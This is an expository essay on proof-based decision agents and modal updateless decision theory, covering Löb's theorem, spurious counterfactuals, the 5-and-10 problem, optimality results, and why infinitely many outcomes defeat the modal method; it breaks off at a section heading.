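# Choosing the action with the highest proven utility: time-limited proof search when there are infinitely many possible outcomes

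## Choosing an action by proving what it leads to

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses an action by proving theorems about its own choice. It has a finite list of possible actions and the source code of the world it belongs to. For each action, it searches for a proof that taking the action leads to a particular utility (a number measuring how good the result is). It then takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. Such programs are far too slow for real problems, but decision theorists use them as models because they are simple enough that one can prove what they will do and then ask whether they chose well.

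The models date from about 2010, when a few contributors to the web forum LessWrong were trying to make updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009, precise. Its central idea is that an agent should consider what follows from each output its algorithm could give, wherever in the world that algorithm runs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later took up the models.

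Much of the exact theory covers worlds with finitely many possible outcomes, where we can calculate the agent's choice without a search. In late 2014 Abram Demski, who has worked at MIRI, remarked that this fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, and that the agent must then search for proofs for a limited time and take the action with the highest proven utility. Understanding this remark requires a little logic and some idea of how a program can reason about actions it won't take.

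### A world program that contains its agent

U() is the world program and A() is the agent program. U() takes no input, runs A() at one or more points, and returns a utility. A() returns one of finitely many actions. It has the full text of both programs, and can contain its own text through a standard programming trick called quining. There is no randomness and no missing information.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, fits this mould. A person faces an open box holding 1,000 dollars and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that the person would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Vladimir Slepnev wrote the story as a program, first in 2010 and again, with a slightly different agent, in *A model of UDT with a halting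 oracle* (2011). With action 1 for the closed box alone and action 2 for both, it comes to this:

```
def U():
    predicted = A()
    closed_box = 1000000 if predicted == 1 else 0
    taken = A()
    if taken == 1:
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

The first call to A() is the predictor's simulation and the second is the act itself. A deterministic program returns the same value both times, so U() can only return 1,000,000 or 1,000.

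Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, evaluates an action by changing the act and holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Here it varies `taken` and holds `predicted` fixed, so action 2 comes out worth 1,000 more whatever the predictor did. But `taken` and `predicted` are equal in every run of U(). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the same objection in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, using a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Causal reasoning recommends defecting because it compares cases in which one program cooperates and its copy defects, which is logically impossible.

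*Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that a control problem ordinarily comes with a function from the things one controls to the outcome. U() has no such inputs, and its output is fixed before A() has computed anything. Soares and Fallenstein note in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that the agent will select exactly one action, so the question of what would happen if it selected another looks ill-defined. The agent still has to answer that question to compare its actions.

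### Provable and true

A formal system S consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements. A proof in S is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a computer can check it. The usual choice for S is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for adding and multiplying natural numbers and for mathematical induction. One can encode a program's text as a number and a finished run of it as another, so "A() returns 1" becomes a statement of arithmetic. One can encode proofs the same way, so for each statement φ there is also a statement of arithmetic meaning "φ is provable in PA", which logicians write □φ.

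S is sound if every statement it proves about the natural numbers is true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that for any sound system of this kind, some true statements have no proof. S also cannot prove its own soundness. So when someone argues "S proves that the agent takes action 1, therefore the agent takes action 1", they are reasoning from outside S, because they assume that S is sound and the agent cannot derive that in S.

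An agent can find out whether a statement φ has a proof by checking all possible proofs, shortest first. This search ends if a proof exists and runs forever if none does, but there is no general way to tell during a long search which will happen. A halting oracle, an imagined device that determines whether any given program halts, would solve this problem. The agent could give it the program that searches for a proof of φ and learn whether φ is provable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do what the oracle does. Soares and Fallenstein call the oracle in their own proof-based agent forgivable because they mean the agent as a definition of choosing the best action, not as a practical algorithm.

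The last piece of logic is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem is that if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ. This may be surprising, because □φ → φ only means "if φ is provable, then φ", and one might expect S to prove that for every φ.

The reason is self-reference. Coding lets us write a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". If L had a proof, S would prove this conditional. S could also check the proof and so prove that L is provable, which would give φ. S can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □L → □φ. If S also proves □φ → φ, it proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. So S proves L, hence also □L, and hence φ.

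Patrick LaVictoire, in the introduction that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces, says the institute is interested in the theorem because it shows the basic kind of self-reference at work when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. A proof-based agent acts on the proofs it finds, so a proof that it will do something can lead it to do that thing. In that case, □φ → φ can be a provable fact about how the agent works, and not just an expression of trust in S.

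### The implication that stands for "what would happen if"

The agent needs a formal substitute for "if I took action a, the utility would be u". The models use the plain logical implication A()=a → U()=u, which is false only when the agent takes a and the utility is not u.

This works well on Newcomb's problem. If A()=1, both calls return 1, the closed box holds 1,000,000, and U() returns 1,000,000. If A()=2, the closed box is empty and U() returns 1,000. These derivations prove both implications in S without using the code of A(). An agent that finds both proofs and compares the utilities takes action 1. As Slepnev (2010) observed in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, taking action 1 makes the premise of the first implication true, so the agent does receive the 1,000,000. The premise of the second implication is false.

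Replacing each call to A() with a constant and running the result would give the same two numbers with less computation. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) grants that this evaluates actions correctly when the world depends only on what the agent does, but still prefers the implication because the aim is to model agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a differently written program B(). If S proves that B() and A() return the same value, the two derivations still work with one extra step, and nobody has to mark in advance which parts of the world count as the agent.

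Conditional probability is another candidate, but it is undefined for actions the agent knows it will not take, which the agent still needs to evaluate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that the agent gives such an action probability zero, so conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. Implication always has a truth value, but any implication from an action not taken is true. If the agent takes action 1, then A()=2 is false, so A()=2 → U()=u holds for u = 1,000, u = 0 and u = 10^100. Slepnev's 2011 example of such a true implication is that if the agent had chosen differently, Santa would have appeared.

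S can also prove these empty truths. If A() returns 1, S can prove A()=1 by tracing the run step by step, and can then derive any statement from A()=2. A theorem of the form A()=a → U()=u that holds only because the agent does not take a is a spurious implication, usually called a "spurious counterfactual" in the literature. An honest proof derives the result from the action without relying on the agent not taking it. Both derivations for Newcomb's problem are honest in this sense.

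Nobody in these discussions had a test that would let the agent discard spurious implications. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested calling an implication silly if there is a shorter proof that its premise is false, or that its conclusion is true regardless. Slepnev replied that one can defeat such a criterion by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

The harm a spurious implication does depends on whether the utility it gives is too high or too low. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent proved A()=2 → U()=10^100 before acting. It would take action 2 and receive 1,000, so S would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if S is sound. This protection covers only an agent reasoning about its own action. Soares and Fallenstein describe how a proof-based procedure fails when it advises some other program. In their example, the program always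 returns Low, although High would bring the best outcome, Med the next best and Low the worst. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so PA also proves that returning Med leads to the best outcome, and a procedure that checks Med before High recommends Med.

A spurious implication that gives an action too low a utility is not refuted this way. The agent avoids the action because of the low utility, so the implication's antecedent is false and the implication is true.

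### The 5-and-10 problem

The standard illustration is almost insultingly easy. Action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1: return 5
    if A() == 2: return 10
```

Let the agent search for proofs in some fixed order, keep the first implication it finds for each action, and take the action with the higher utility once it has one for each. Honest proofs of A()=1 → U()=5 and A()=2 → U()=10 both exist and are short. Even so, the agent may take the 5. Benson-Tilsen sets out the argument line by line, with a (∗) on the lines that need knowledge of the order in which the agent searches. In the notation used here it runs:

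1. S proves A()=1 → U()=5, directly from the text of U().
2. S proves □(A()=1 → U()=5), since S can check the proof from line 1.
3. (∗) S proves that the agent finds that proof, and so puts 5 beside action 1.
4. S proves □(A()=1) → □(A()≠2), since the agent takes only one action.
5. S proves □(A()=1) → □(A()=2 → U()=0), since anything follows from a false premise.
6. (∗) S proves that, if □(A()=1), the agent finds the proof of A()=2 → U()=0, and so puts 0 beside action 2.
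7. S proves □(A()=1) → A()=1, since 5 is more than 0.
8. By Löb's theorem, S proves A()=1.

If S is sound, the agent takes the 5. The argument contains nothing false. The agent avoids action 2 because it has proved that action 2 leads to 0, and this is provable because it avoids action 2.

The argument depends on the starred lines, which go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it, and finds it first". For this step, S has to prove that a proof of A()=2 → U()=0, if there is one, comes before any proof that gives action 2 a different utility. This condition cannot hold for both actions. If it did, the same eight lines with the actions exchanged would prove A()=2, and S would be inconsistent.

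A halting oracle does not remove the problem, and in one respect it makes the starred lines easier to satisfy. Suppose the agent uses its oracle to test possible utilities for each action in a fixed sequence, and stops at the first one for which the implication is provable. For the first utility it tests, the agent finds a proof exactly when one exists. If it tests 5 first for action 1 and 0 first for action 2, all eight lines hold and it takes the 5. If it instead tests 10 first for action 2, the oracle confirms that the honest proof exists, and the agent takes the 10. The agent's choice therefore depends on the order of its tests, even though the world is the same in both cases.

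Demski and Garrabrant give a variant in which searching longer guarantees the mistake. Their agent spends some time looking for a single proof of the joint statement "A()=1 → U()=x, and A()=2 → U()=y", with x and y drawn from 0, 5 and 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes action 1. Otherwise it defaults to action 2, which is the right choice. Let φ be the joint statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If φ is provable and the search is long enough, the agent takes action 1. Then φ is true, its first half because action 1 does yield 5 and its second half because the agent does not take action 2. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Given enough time, the agent therefore always takes action 1 and gets 5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because the agent's code treats the two actions differently, requiring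 a proof for action 1 but not for action 2. In an agent that treats the actions alike, the result again depends on the search order.

Vladimir Nesov's remedy was the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that S proves it will not take. A sound S therefore cannot prove in advance that the agent will avoid an action.

### Demski's proposal

Slepnev, under the name cousin_it, published another way to handle the problem in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The post describes the agent and the world in provability logic, the propositional logic in which □p means "p is provable". The Alignment Forum dates the post 24 August 2017, but it is almost three years older, since one comment on it is dated 5 November 2014 and Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* (2014) linked to it ten days later. Demski's proposal, in the replies to the post,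 apparently dates from the same month.

Slepnev's agent considers every sentence of the form "if such an action, then such an outcome", of which there are finitely many, finds the provable ones, and picks the action paired with the outcome it ranks highest. In one comment, Demski suggested letting the outcomes stand for expected utilities so that the method could handle chance. Exact expected values are very often intractable, so the agent might instead look for lower bounds, proving theorems of the form A()=a → U()≥u rather than A()=a → U()=u.

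In a further comment, Demski wrote that because the agent does not have to be told where in the world it is, the world itself can be unknown. One can use a prior over all programs, which assigns a probability to every program that might be the world. Demski contrasted this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which also spreads its belief over all computable environments but is outside them and interacts with them through fixed channels for actions and observations. Demski's agent would have no special interface. It would treat any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy of itself, and it would search for proofs that a given action yields at least a given expected utility.

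When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, Demski continued, "modal tricks to do this without a halting oracle won't work", so the agent must search for proofs "for some bounded time" and then take "the action with highest proven utility". A third comment added that such an agent already has a sort of chicken rule. If it proved that it would not take some action, it could go on to prove arbitrarily good results for that action, and would then have reason to take it.

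These claims come from a few sentences in a comment thread, which give hardly any argument for them. Some need little argument. The treatment of copies follows from how implication works, and Demski conceded that assigning utilities to arbitrary programs is "a non-obvious procedure". More argument is needed for the steps from infinitely many outcomes to the lack of a modal method, from there to a time limit, and from a time limit to choosing the highest proven utility. An infinite range of utilities might still reduce to finitely many cases that affect the choice. The claim about modal tricks covers only agents without an oracle, which leaves open what an agent with one could do. The 5-and-10 problem is also a reason to doubt that an agent that proves more will choose better, although Benson-Tilsen's eight-line argument applies to an agent that accepts the first theorem it finds about each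 action, while Demski's agent keeps searching until its time runs out.

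## The modal method for finitely many outcomes

Slepnev's agent checks only finitely many implications, all built from statements like "I take action 1" and "the best outcome occurs". Before it passes over an implication, it has to establish that no proof exists. If the world program's dependence on the agent is simple enough to write in provability logic, a short calculation shows which of the implications are provable, so the agent doesn't need a halting oracle.

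The technique came from game theory. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that read each other's source code and then play the game once. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. For two copies of FairBot, PA proves "if it is provable that we cooperate, then we cooperate", so by Löb's theorem it proves that they cooperate. The paper treats such programs as formulas of provability logic, and two of its authors wrote software that calculates how any two of them play. Slepnev treated one agent and its world program the same way. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher and another of the paper's authors, then worked out much of the theory in a series of forum posts, where the agent is called modal UDT.

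### Provability logic

Logicians have studied provability logic since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. The standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain propositional variables, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and the box. Its axioms, which *Provability and Interpretability Logics with Restricted Realizations* (2020) lists, are the propositional tautologies and all formulas of these two forms:

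- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □(□p → p) → □p

The first axiom means that if p and p → q are both provable, then so is q. The second is Löb's theorem written as a formula. The two rules allow us to infer q from p and p → q, and □p from any theorem p.

We translate a formula of GL into arithmetic by replacing each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and each box with "PA proves that". If GL proves a formula, PA proves all its translations. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that, conversely, if PA proves all translations of a formula, GL proves the formula. We can therefore use GL to reason about a proof-based agent without handling actual proofs in PA.

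### The world program and the agent as formulas

The method starts with a list of m actions and a list of n outcomes. The outcomes are ordered from best to worst, and equally good outcomes share a place. Let Aᵢ be the statement that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ the statement that outcome j occurs. GL must be able to prove that exactly one of the A's and exactly one of the U's are true.

Next, we write each outcome as a formula of the actions. In the 5-and-10 problem, outcome 1 is receiving 10 and outcome 2 is receiving 5, so U₁ ↔ A₂ and U₂ ↔ A₁. In Newcomb's problem, where action 1 is taking the closed box alone, U₁ ↔ A₁ and U₂ ↔ A₂. The actions are outside any modal box in these formulas because the world program only runs the agent. An action inside a modal box would mean that the world program responds to what PA can prove about the agent.

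The agent goes through the outcomes from the best down. For each outcome it tests the actions in order, and it takes the first action that provably yields that outcome:

```
def A():
    for j in 1, ..., n:          # outcomes, best first
        for i in 1, ..., m:      # actions
            if Provable("A() takes action i → outcome j occurs"):
                return i
    return 1                     # default action
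```

To turn this into formulas, let (j, i) stand for the test of action i against outcome j. The agent takes action i if one of the tests for i succeeds and every earlier test fails:

Aᵢ ↔ for some j: □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ), and ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) for every pair (l, k) tested before (j, i)

"For some j" abbreviates a disjunction with n members, one for each outcome. The formula for A₁ has one more member, for the case where all mn tests fail and the agent takes its default action.

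Slepnev's version, which collects all the provable implications before choosing, gives the same result. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, Fallenstein gives a mechanical way to translate either program. The method runs the code once for each possible set of provable implications, as if exactly those were provable, and records which action it returns. Then Aᵢ is the disjunction of the cases that return i. Two actions and two outcomes give sixteen cases.

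In the agent's formulas, every A and every U is inside a box. The agent can't run its own world program, because the world program runs the agent, which would start an infinite regress. The agent can only reason about what the world program does, and GL represents this reasoning with a box.

### Solving for the action

The outcomes are now formulas of the actions, and the actions are formulas of the outcomes. Substituting one into the other defines each action partly in terms of itself. Such a definition may have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or many, like p ↔ p, which every statement satisfies.

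The fixed-point theorem of GL rules out both problems when every p in F(p) is inside a box. In that case, there is a formula H without p such that GL proves H ↔ F(H), and any other solution is provably equivalent to H. The theorem extends to several formulas that refer to one another, and its proof shows how to construct the solutions. For example, p ↔ ¬□p, Gödel's "I am not provable", has the solution ¬□⊥, which means that PA proves no contradiction.

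PA can prove from the source code that the sentence "A() returns i" satisfies the equation for Aᵢ, as does the formula Hᵢ from the theorem. Barasz and colleagues show that the uniqueness of solutions carries over to sentences of arithmetic, so PA proves that "A() returns i" and Hᵢ are equivalent. Anything we learn about the formula therefore holds for the program, even though the program uses an oracle.

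The last step is to find out whether Hᵢ is true. Hᵢ is a closed formula, so it contains no variables, only ⊥, ⊤, connectives and boxes. We evaluate such formulas on a line of possible worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, which are a bookkeeping device unrelated to the world program U(). Connectives work as usual at each world, and □p is true at a world if p is true at all lower-numbered worlds. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. In general, □ᵏ⊥, which is ⊥ with k boxes in front, is true at worlds 0 to k−1 and false from world k on.

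GL proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at every world on the line. The formula is true exactly when it holds at every world sufficiently far along the line. This follows from a theorem that Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, calls one of the oldest results in the subject: every closed formula is equivalent to a combination, by ordinary connectives, of formulas of the form □ᵏ⊥. Each □ᵏ⊥ with k ≥ 1 is false because PA is sound, and it is also false at every world from k on. So sufficiently far along the line, all the □ᵏ⊥ in the combination have their actual truth values, and so does the whole formula.

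The low-numbered worlds are stranger. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. We can dismiss this possibility, but the agent reasons in PA, which cannot prove its own consistency.

In practice, one need not construct Hᵢ. The agent's formulas mention actions and outcomes only inside boxes, so its action at each world depends only on what happens at lower worlds, and one can fill in the line from world 0 upward. The values soon stop changing, because a boxed formula that has become false stays false, so each box changes at most once. If no box changes from one world to the next, none will change later. When the world program's formulas contain no boxes, the only boxes are the agent's mn tests, and everything has settled by world mn.

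Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Provability logic* notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether GL proves a closed formula. For formulas with variables, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Fallenstein at first thought the calculation was possible "at least in principle", but he and Nate Soares later extended the software for the Prisoner's Dilemma programs to run modal UDT.

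### The 5-and-10 problem again

Let the agent test action 1, the one that pays 5, before action 2. Its first test is whether A₁ → U₁ is provable. U₁ is the same as A₂, and the agent takes only one action, so A₁ → A₂ amounts to ¬A₁. The first test therefore asks whether □¬A₁ holds. The second test is for A₂ → U₁, which is A₂ → A₂ and always provable. The agent never gets past the second test, and its whole formula reduces to

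A₁ ↔ □¬A₁

| World | □¬A₁ | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | true | 1 |
| 1 | false, since the agent takes action 1 at world 0 | 2 |
| 2 and above | false, for the same reason | 2 |

A₁ has the same values as □⊥, so the two are equivalent. The agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so it takes action 2 and receives 10.

The Löbian argument that led an earlier agent to get only 5 does not apply here, because this agent looks for a proof that action 2 yields 10 before it considers any worse outcome, and that proof always exists.

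PA cannot prove that this agent will avoid action 1, since that would amount to proving PA's own consistency. An ordinary program that fills in the table and returns the settled value also takes action 2, but PA can prove this from the program's run. The two programs do equally well if the world program only runs its agent, but they may get different outcomes if the world program depends on what PA can prove about the agent.

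### Why spurious implications do no harm here

If the agent tests action 2 first, its first test succeeds at every world, so A₂ is ⊤ and A₁ is ⊥. PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, and so proves the spurious implication that action 1 would yield 10. cousin_it originally wrote that the design makes such implications unprovable. Fallenstein gave this case in a comment as a counterexample, and suggested that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications. The post now claims only that spurious implications never lead to a suboptimal outcome, and leaves the proof as an exercise.

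The agent does at least as well as the best outcome that PA proves for any action. To see this, suppose PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, whether or not the proof is spurious. The agent's search then stops at that test or an earlier one, say the test of action k against outcome l, where l is at least as good as j. The agent takes action k. Since PA is sound, Aₖ → Uₗ is true, so outcome l occurs.

The remaining spurious implications give an action too bad an outcome, and soundness does not rule them out. The agent tests such an implication after the genuine one for the same action, so the spurious one cannot prevent it from finding the genuine one. This depends on the order of the tests. The oracle agent that checked for 0 before 10 had the same implications available and took the 5.

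This guarantee covers only what PA can prove. If an action would lead to something better but PA can't prove that it would, the order in which the agent searches for proofs doesn't help it find that action.

### The optimality theorem

That happens in the following problem with two outcomes. Action 1 leads to the better outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 leads to it if PA is inconsistent. The agent should obviously take action 1.

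In every problem, the agent takes action 1 at world 0, because its first test automatically succeeds there. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □⊥ → A₁. By contraposition, taking action 2 implies that PA is consistent, and hence that action 2 brings the worse outcome. PA proves none of the three implications that the agent tests before this one, so the agent acts on the proof that action 2 brings the worse outcome and takes action 2.

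Adding the axiom ¬□⊥ solves this problem, because the agent can then prove that action 1 brings the better outcome, and it takes that action. Fallenstein showed that for every problem in a large class, some true axiom does the same. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein proved an earlier version of the theorem, for agents with a limit on the length of their proofs. That result came out of Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI.

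The class consists of the provably extensional problems. Write P(a) for the formulas that give the outcomes when the agent's actions are a = (a₁, …, aₘ). The problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In words, GL proves that two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein offered this as a definition of a "fair" problem, one where the same action leads to the same outcome however the agent chose it. A problem meets this definition whenever its formulas have no action variable inside a box, as in 5-and-10 and the consistency problem just described.

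Let f(i) be the outcome that action i actually produces in such a problem. The theorem is that there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best of the outcomes f(1), …, f(m) if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. No agent can do better, because every agent takes one of these actions. The calculation can still be done in GL, since PA with the axiom φ proves ψ exactly when PA alone proves φ → ψ. So the agent tests □(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)) instead of □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ).

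For the proof, let φ be the complete table of actions and outcomes: "an agent that always takes action 1 gets outcome f(1), and an agent that always takes action 2 gets outcome f(2)", and so on. φ is true by the definition of f. Let i* be an action with the best outcome, and let j* be that outcome.

1. If the agent takes i*, it takes the same action as the agent that always takes i*.
2. By provable extensionality, the two get the same outcome.
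3. According to φ, that outcome is j*.
4. So PA with φ proves that taking i* leads to j*.
5. PA with φ is sound, so the argument about the order of the tests applies. The agent gets j* or better, and nothing better is available.

An obvious objection is that φ gives the agent the answers. A follow-up post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, partly answers this objection. Following a suggestion from Paul Christiano, Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on the same problem if modal UDT's formal system is sound and can prove the rival's action and outcome on that problem. The proof is nearly the same as the earlier one. If modal UDT took the rival's action, it would get the rival's outcome. Modal UDT can prove this, so it gets that outcome or a better one.

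Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that no axiom needs to be tailored to the problem. Any true closed formula φ is true at every world from some n on, and ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the worlds from n on. So ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ holds at every world, and GL proves it. A strong enough consistency axiom therefore implies the whole table of actions and outcomes.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) uses PA+1 to mean PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 to mean PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each provably extensional problem, modal UDT is optimal when it uses PA+n for any sufficiently large n. I consider this a real answer to the complaint, because someone who builds the agent can choose a large n without knowing which problem it will meet.

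 No single n is enough for every problem, however, and one can construct the exceptions on purpose.

### Evil problems

The LessWrong user drnickbone argued that every decision theory fails on some fair problem that a simple rival solves. Fallenstein formalized the argument in provability logic and called the resulting problems "evil". Each evil problem is built around one decision theory, the victim. The world program computes what the victim does on this same problem and compares it with what the actual agent does. The agent gets the second-best outcome if the two actions match and the best outcome if they differ.

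The definition is circular, but the fixed-point theorem gives the victim's action as a closed formula. The actual agent's action appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. This makes the problem subtler than one whose world program checks the agent's source code and penalizes one particular text. Here, an agent loses only if it acts the same way as the victim.

Suppose the victim is modal UDT with PA, and there are two actions and two outcomes. Modal UDT always matches itself, so for this agent U₁ is ⊥ and U₂ is ⊤. Its first two tests reduce to □¬A₁ and □¬A₂, and its third always succeeds. At world 0 it takes action 1. At world 1 the first test fails and the second succeeds, so it takes action 2. From world 2 on, the first two tests fail and the third succeeds, so it takes action 1. The settled value is action 1, which gives modal UDT the second-best outcome, while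 an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best.

The optimality theorem still holds. PA+2 proves that the victim takes action 1, because the extra axioms exclude worlds 0 and 1. Modal UDT with PA+2 therefore proves that action 2 brings the best outcome, and takes that action. But it has an evil problem of its own, as does modal UDT with any later system in the sequence.

One reply concerns the standard of comparison. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein separates two questions: whether a different agent would have done better, and whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. The optimality theorem answers the first. Fallenstein chose that question because it looked easier to analyze, but concedes that the second seems to be what matters. By the second standard, the victim made no mistake. If it had returned action 2, the world program would also have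 calculated its action as 2, and the two would still have matched.

Another reply is that an evil problem contains a question slightly too hard for the agent it targets. Any agent that beats the problem has either reasoned further or been lucky, and the targeted agent could do equally well if someone told it the answer. The modal version supports this, since modal UDT needs only two more axioms to win. Neither reply restores the hope that one agent could be optimal on every fair problem, but both make that hope easier to give up.

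### World programs that respond to what is provable

Fallenstein's second difficulty is more awkward because the agent appears to have all the information it needs. There are two actions and three outcomes:

- U₁ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁
- U₂ ↔ A₂
- U₃ ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁

Action 2 always brings the middle outcome. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it brings the worst. PA is sound, so it cannot prove this about an agent that does take action 1. Anyone who takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome. Modal UDT takes action 2:

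| World | First test to succeed | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A₁ → U₁ | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | A₂ → U₁ | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and above | A₂ → U₂ | 2 | 2 |

The agent takes action 1 only at world 0. Everything is provable there, including the statement that the agent does not take action 1, so action 1 brings the worst outcome. PA therefore proves A₁ → U₃. This implication is spurious because it is true only because the agent does not take action 1. This time, there is no non-spurious proof of A₁ → U₁ for the agent to find first. The guarantee from the order of the tests still holds, but it only guarantees outcome 2.

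The optimality theorem does not apply, since A₁ occurs inside a box and the outcome depends on more than the action. Another possible answer, as with evil problems, is that the agent needs a stronger system. Modal UDT with PA+1 ignores world 0. At world 1 it takes action 1 and gets the best outcome, because PA has not proved that it won't take action 1. The same happens at every later world, so PA+1 solves the problem. But if the world program checks provability in PA+1 instead of PA, the agent with PA+1 fails in the same way.

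Fallenstein's main worry was about a test for trustworthy implications. *Third-person counterfactuals* defines action i as leading to outcome j if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. The second condition excludes implications that follow from a proof that the agent avoids the action. When PA proves no outcome for an action, the definition gives no answer. This happens for action 1 in the consistency problem, so the missing answer signals the failure there. In the three-outcome problem, the definition gives an answer for both actions, and its answer for action 1 is the worst outcome.

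A comment on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a broader definition, which also accepts an implication that PA proves with a true extra axiom, provided that the axiom does not let PA prove ¬Aᵢ. Fallenstein replied that consistency axioms would suffice, and that an agent could try PA first, then PA+1, and so on up to some limit. This helps when PA lacks a proof of the implication, but it does not solve the three-outcome problem. In that problem A₁ is equivalent to □⊥, so adding even the first consistency axiom lets PA prove that the agent does not take action 1.

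Newcomb's problem runs into similar trouble if the predictor uses proofs. When the predictor runs the agent, modal UDT takes the closed box alone and receives 1,000,000. Now suppose that the predictor instead fills the closed box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. There are four possible payoffs, from 1,001,000 down to 0, and the calculation goes as follows:

| World | Closed box | First test to succeed | Action | Payoff |
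| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | full | action 1 yields 1,001,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | full | action 2 yields 1,001,000 | 2 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | action 2 yields 1,001,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | empty | action 1 yields 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and above | empty | none | default | 0 or 1,000 |

The agent proves nothing useful and falls back on its default action. If the default is to take only the closed box, the agent finds it empty, because PA could not prove that the agent would take only that box. A program that always takes only the closed box receives 1,000,000. Fallenstein and Soares had first derived a different result on a whiteboard. After their software produced this one, they rechecked the proof and found the error.

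Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff showed, using two small problems, that no modal agent can handle all problems of this kind. In the first, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes action 1. The second is the same, but with action 2. In each problem, a program that always takes the required action gets the good outcome.

A modal decision theory depends on its decision problem only through boxed formulas, and at world 0 every boxed formula is true, so the theory takes the same action there in both problems. If that is action 1, then "the agent takes action 2" is false at world 0 of the second problem, so PA does not prove it, and the agent loses that problem. If it is action 2, the agent loses the first problem in the same way. Changing the order of the tests, the default action or the strength of the formal system makes no difference, because every test still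 succeeds at world 0.

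## Why infinitely many outcomes defeat the modal method

The modal method is a finite calculation. With m actions and n outcomes, the agent has mn tests, and if the world program only runs its agent, nothing in the table changes after world mn. But a world program that pays in money could return any natural number, so there is no finite n to use in the calculation.

Demski concluded that modal tricks can't replace a halting oracle in this situation. That is roughly right, but the number of outcomes is only part of the reason, since some problems with infinitely many outcomes are easy and there are two-outcome problems that no program can solve.

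### A formula without an end

Suppose an agent has to finish a task and wants to finish it early. Outcome 1 is finishing on day 1, outcome 2 is finishing on day 2, and so on forever. There is a best outcome, so the agent can test the outcomes from the best down, as before. But the formula for Aᵢ is a disjunction with one member for each outcome, so it is now infinitely long. Formulas of GL must be finite, so this is not a formula of GL, and the fixed-point theorem does not apply to it.

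The mechanical translation in *From halting oracles to modal logic* has a worse problem. It runs the agent's code once for each possible set of provable implications. If there are infinitely many implications, there are uncountably many such sets, so the translation could not run the code for all of them even with unlimited time.

We can sometimes shorten the formula. Suppose there are two actions, and PA proves that taking action 2 implies the task is finished on day 4. This implication is the agent's eighth test. Every later member of the disjunction requires the eighth test to have failed, but PA proves that it succeeds, so only the first eight tests matter. If we can also write the first four outcomes as formulas of the actions, the modal method applies again. But we first have to find the proof about day 4. If PA proves no such implication for any day, we can't shorten the formula this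 way.

### No best outcome to start from

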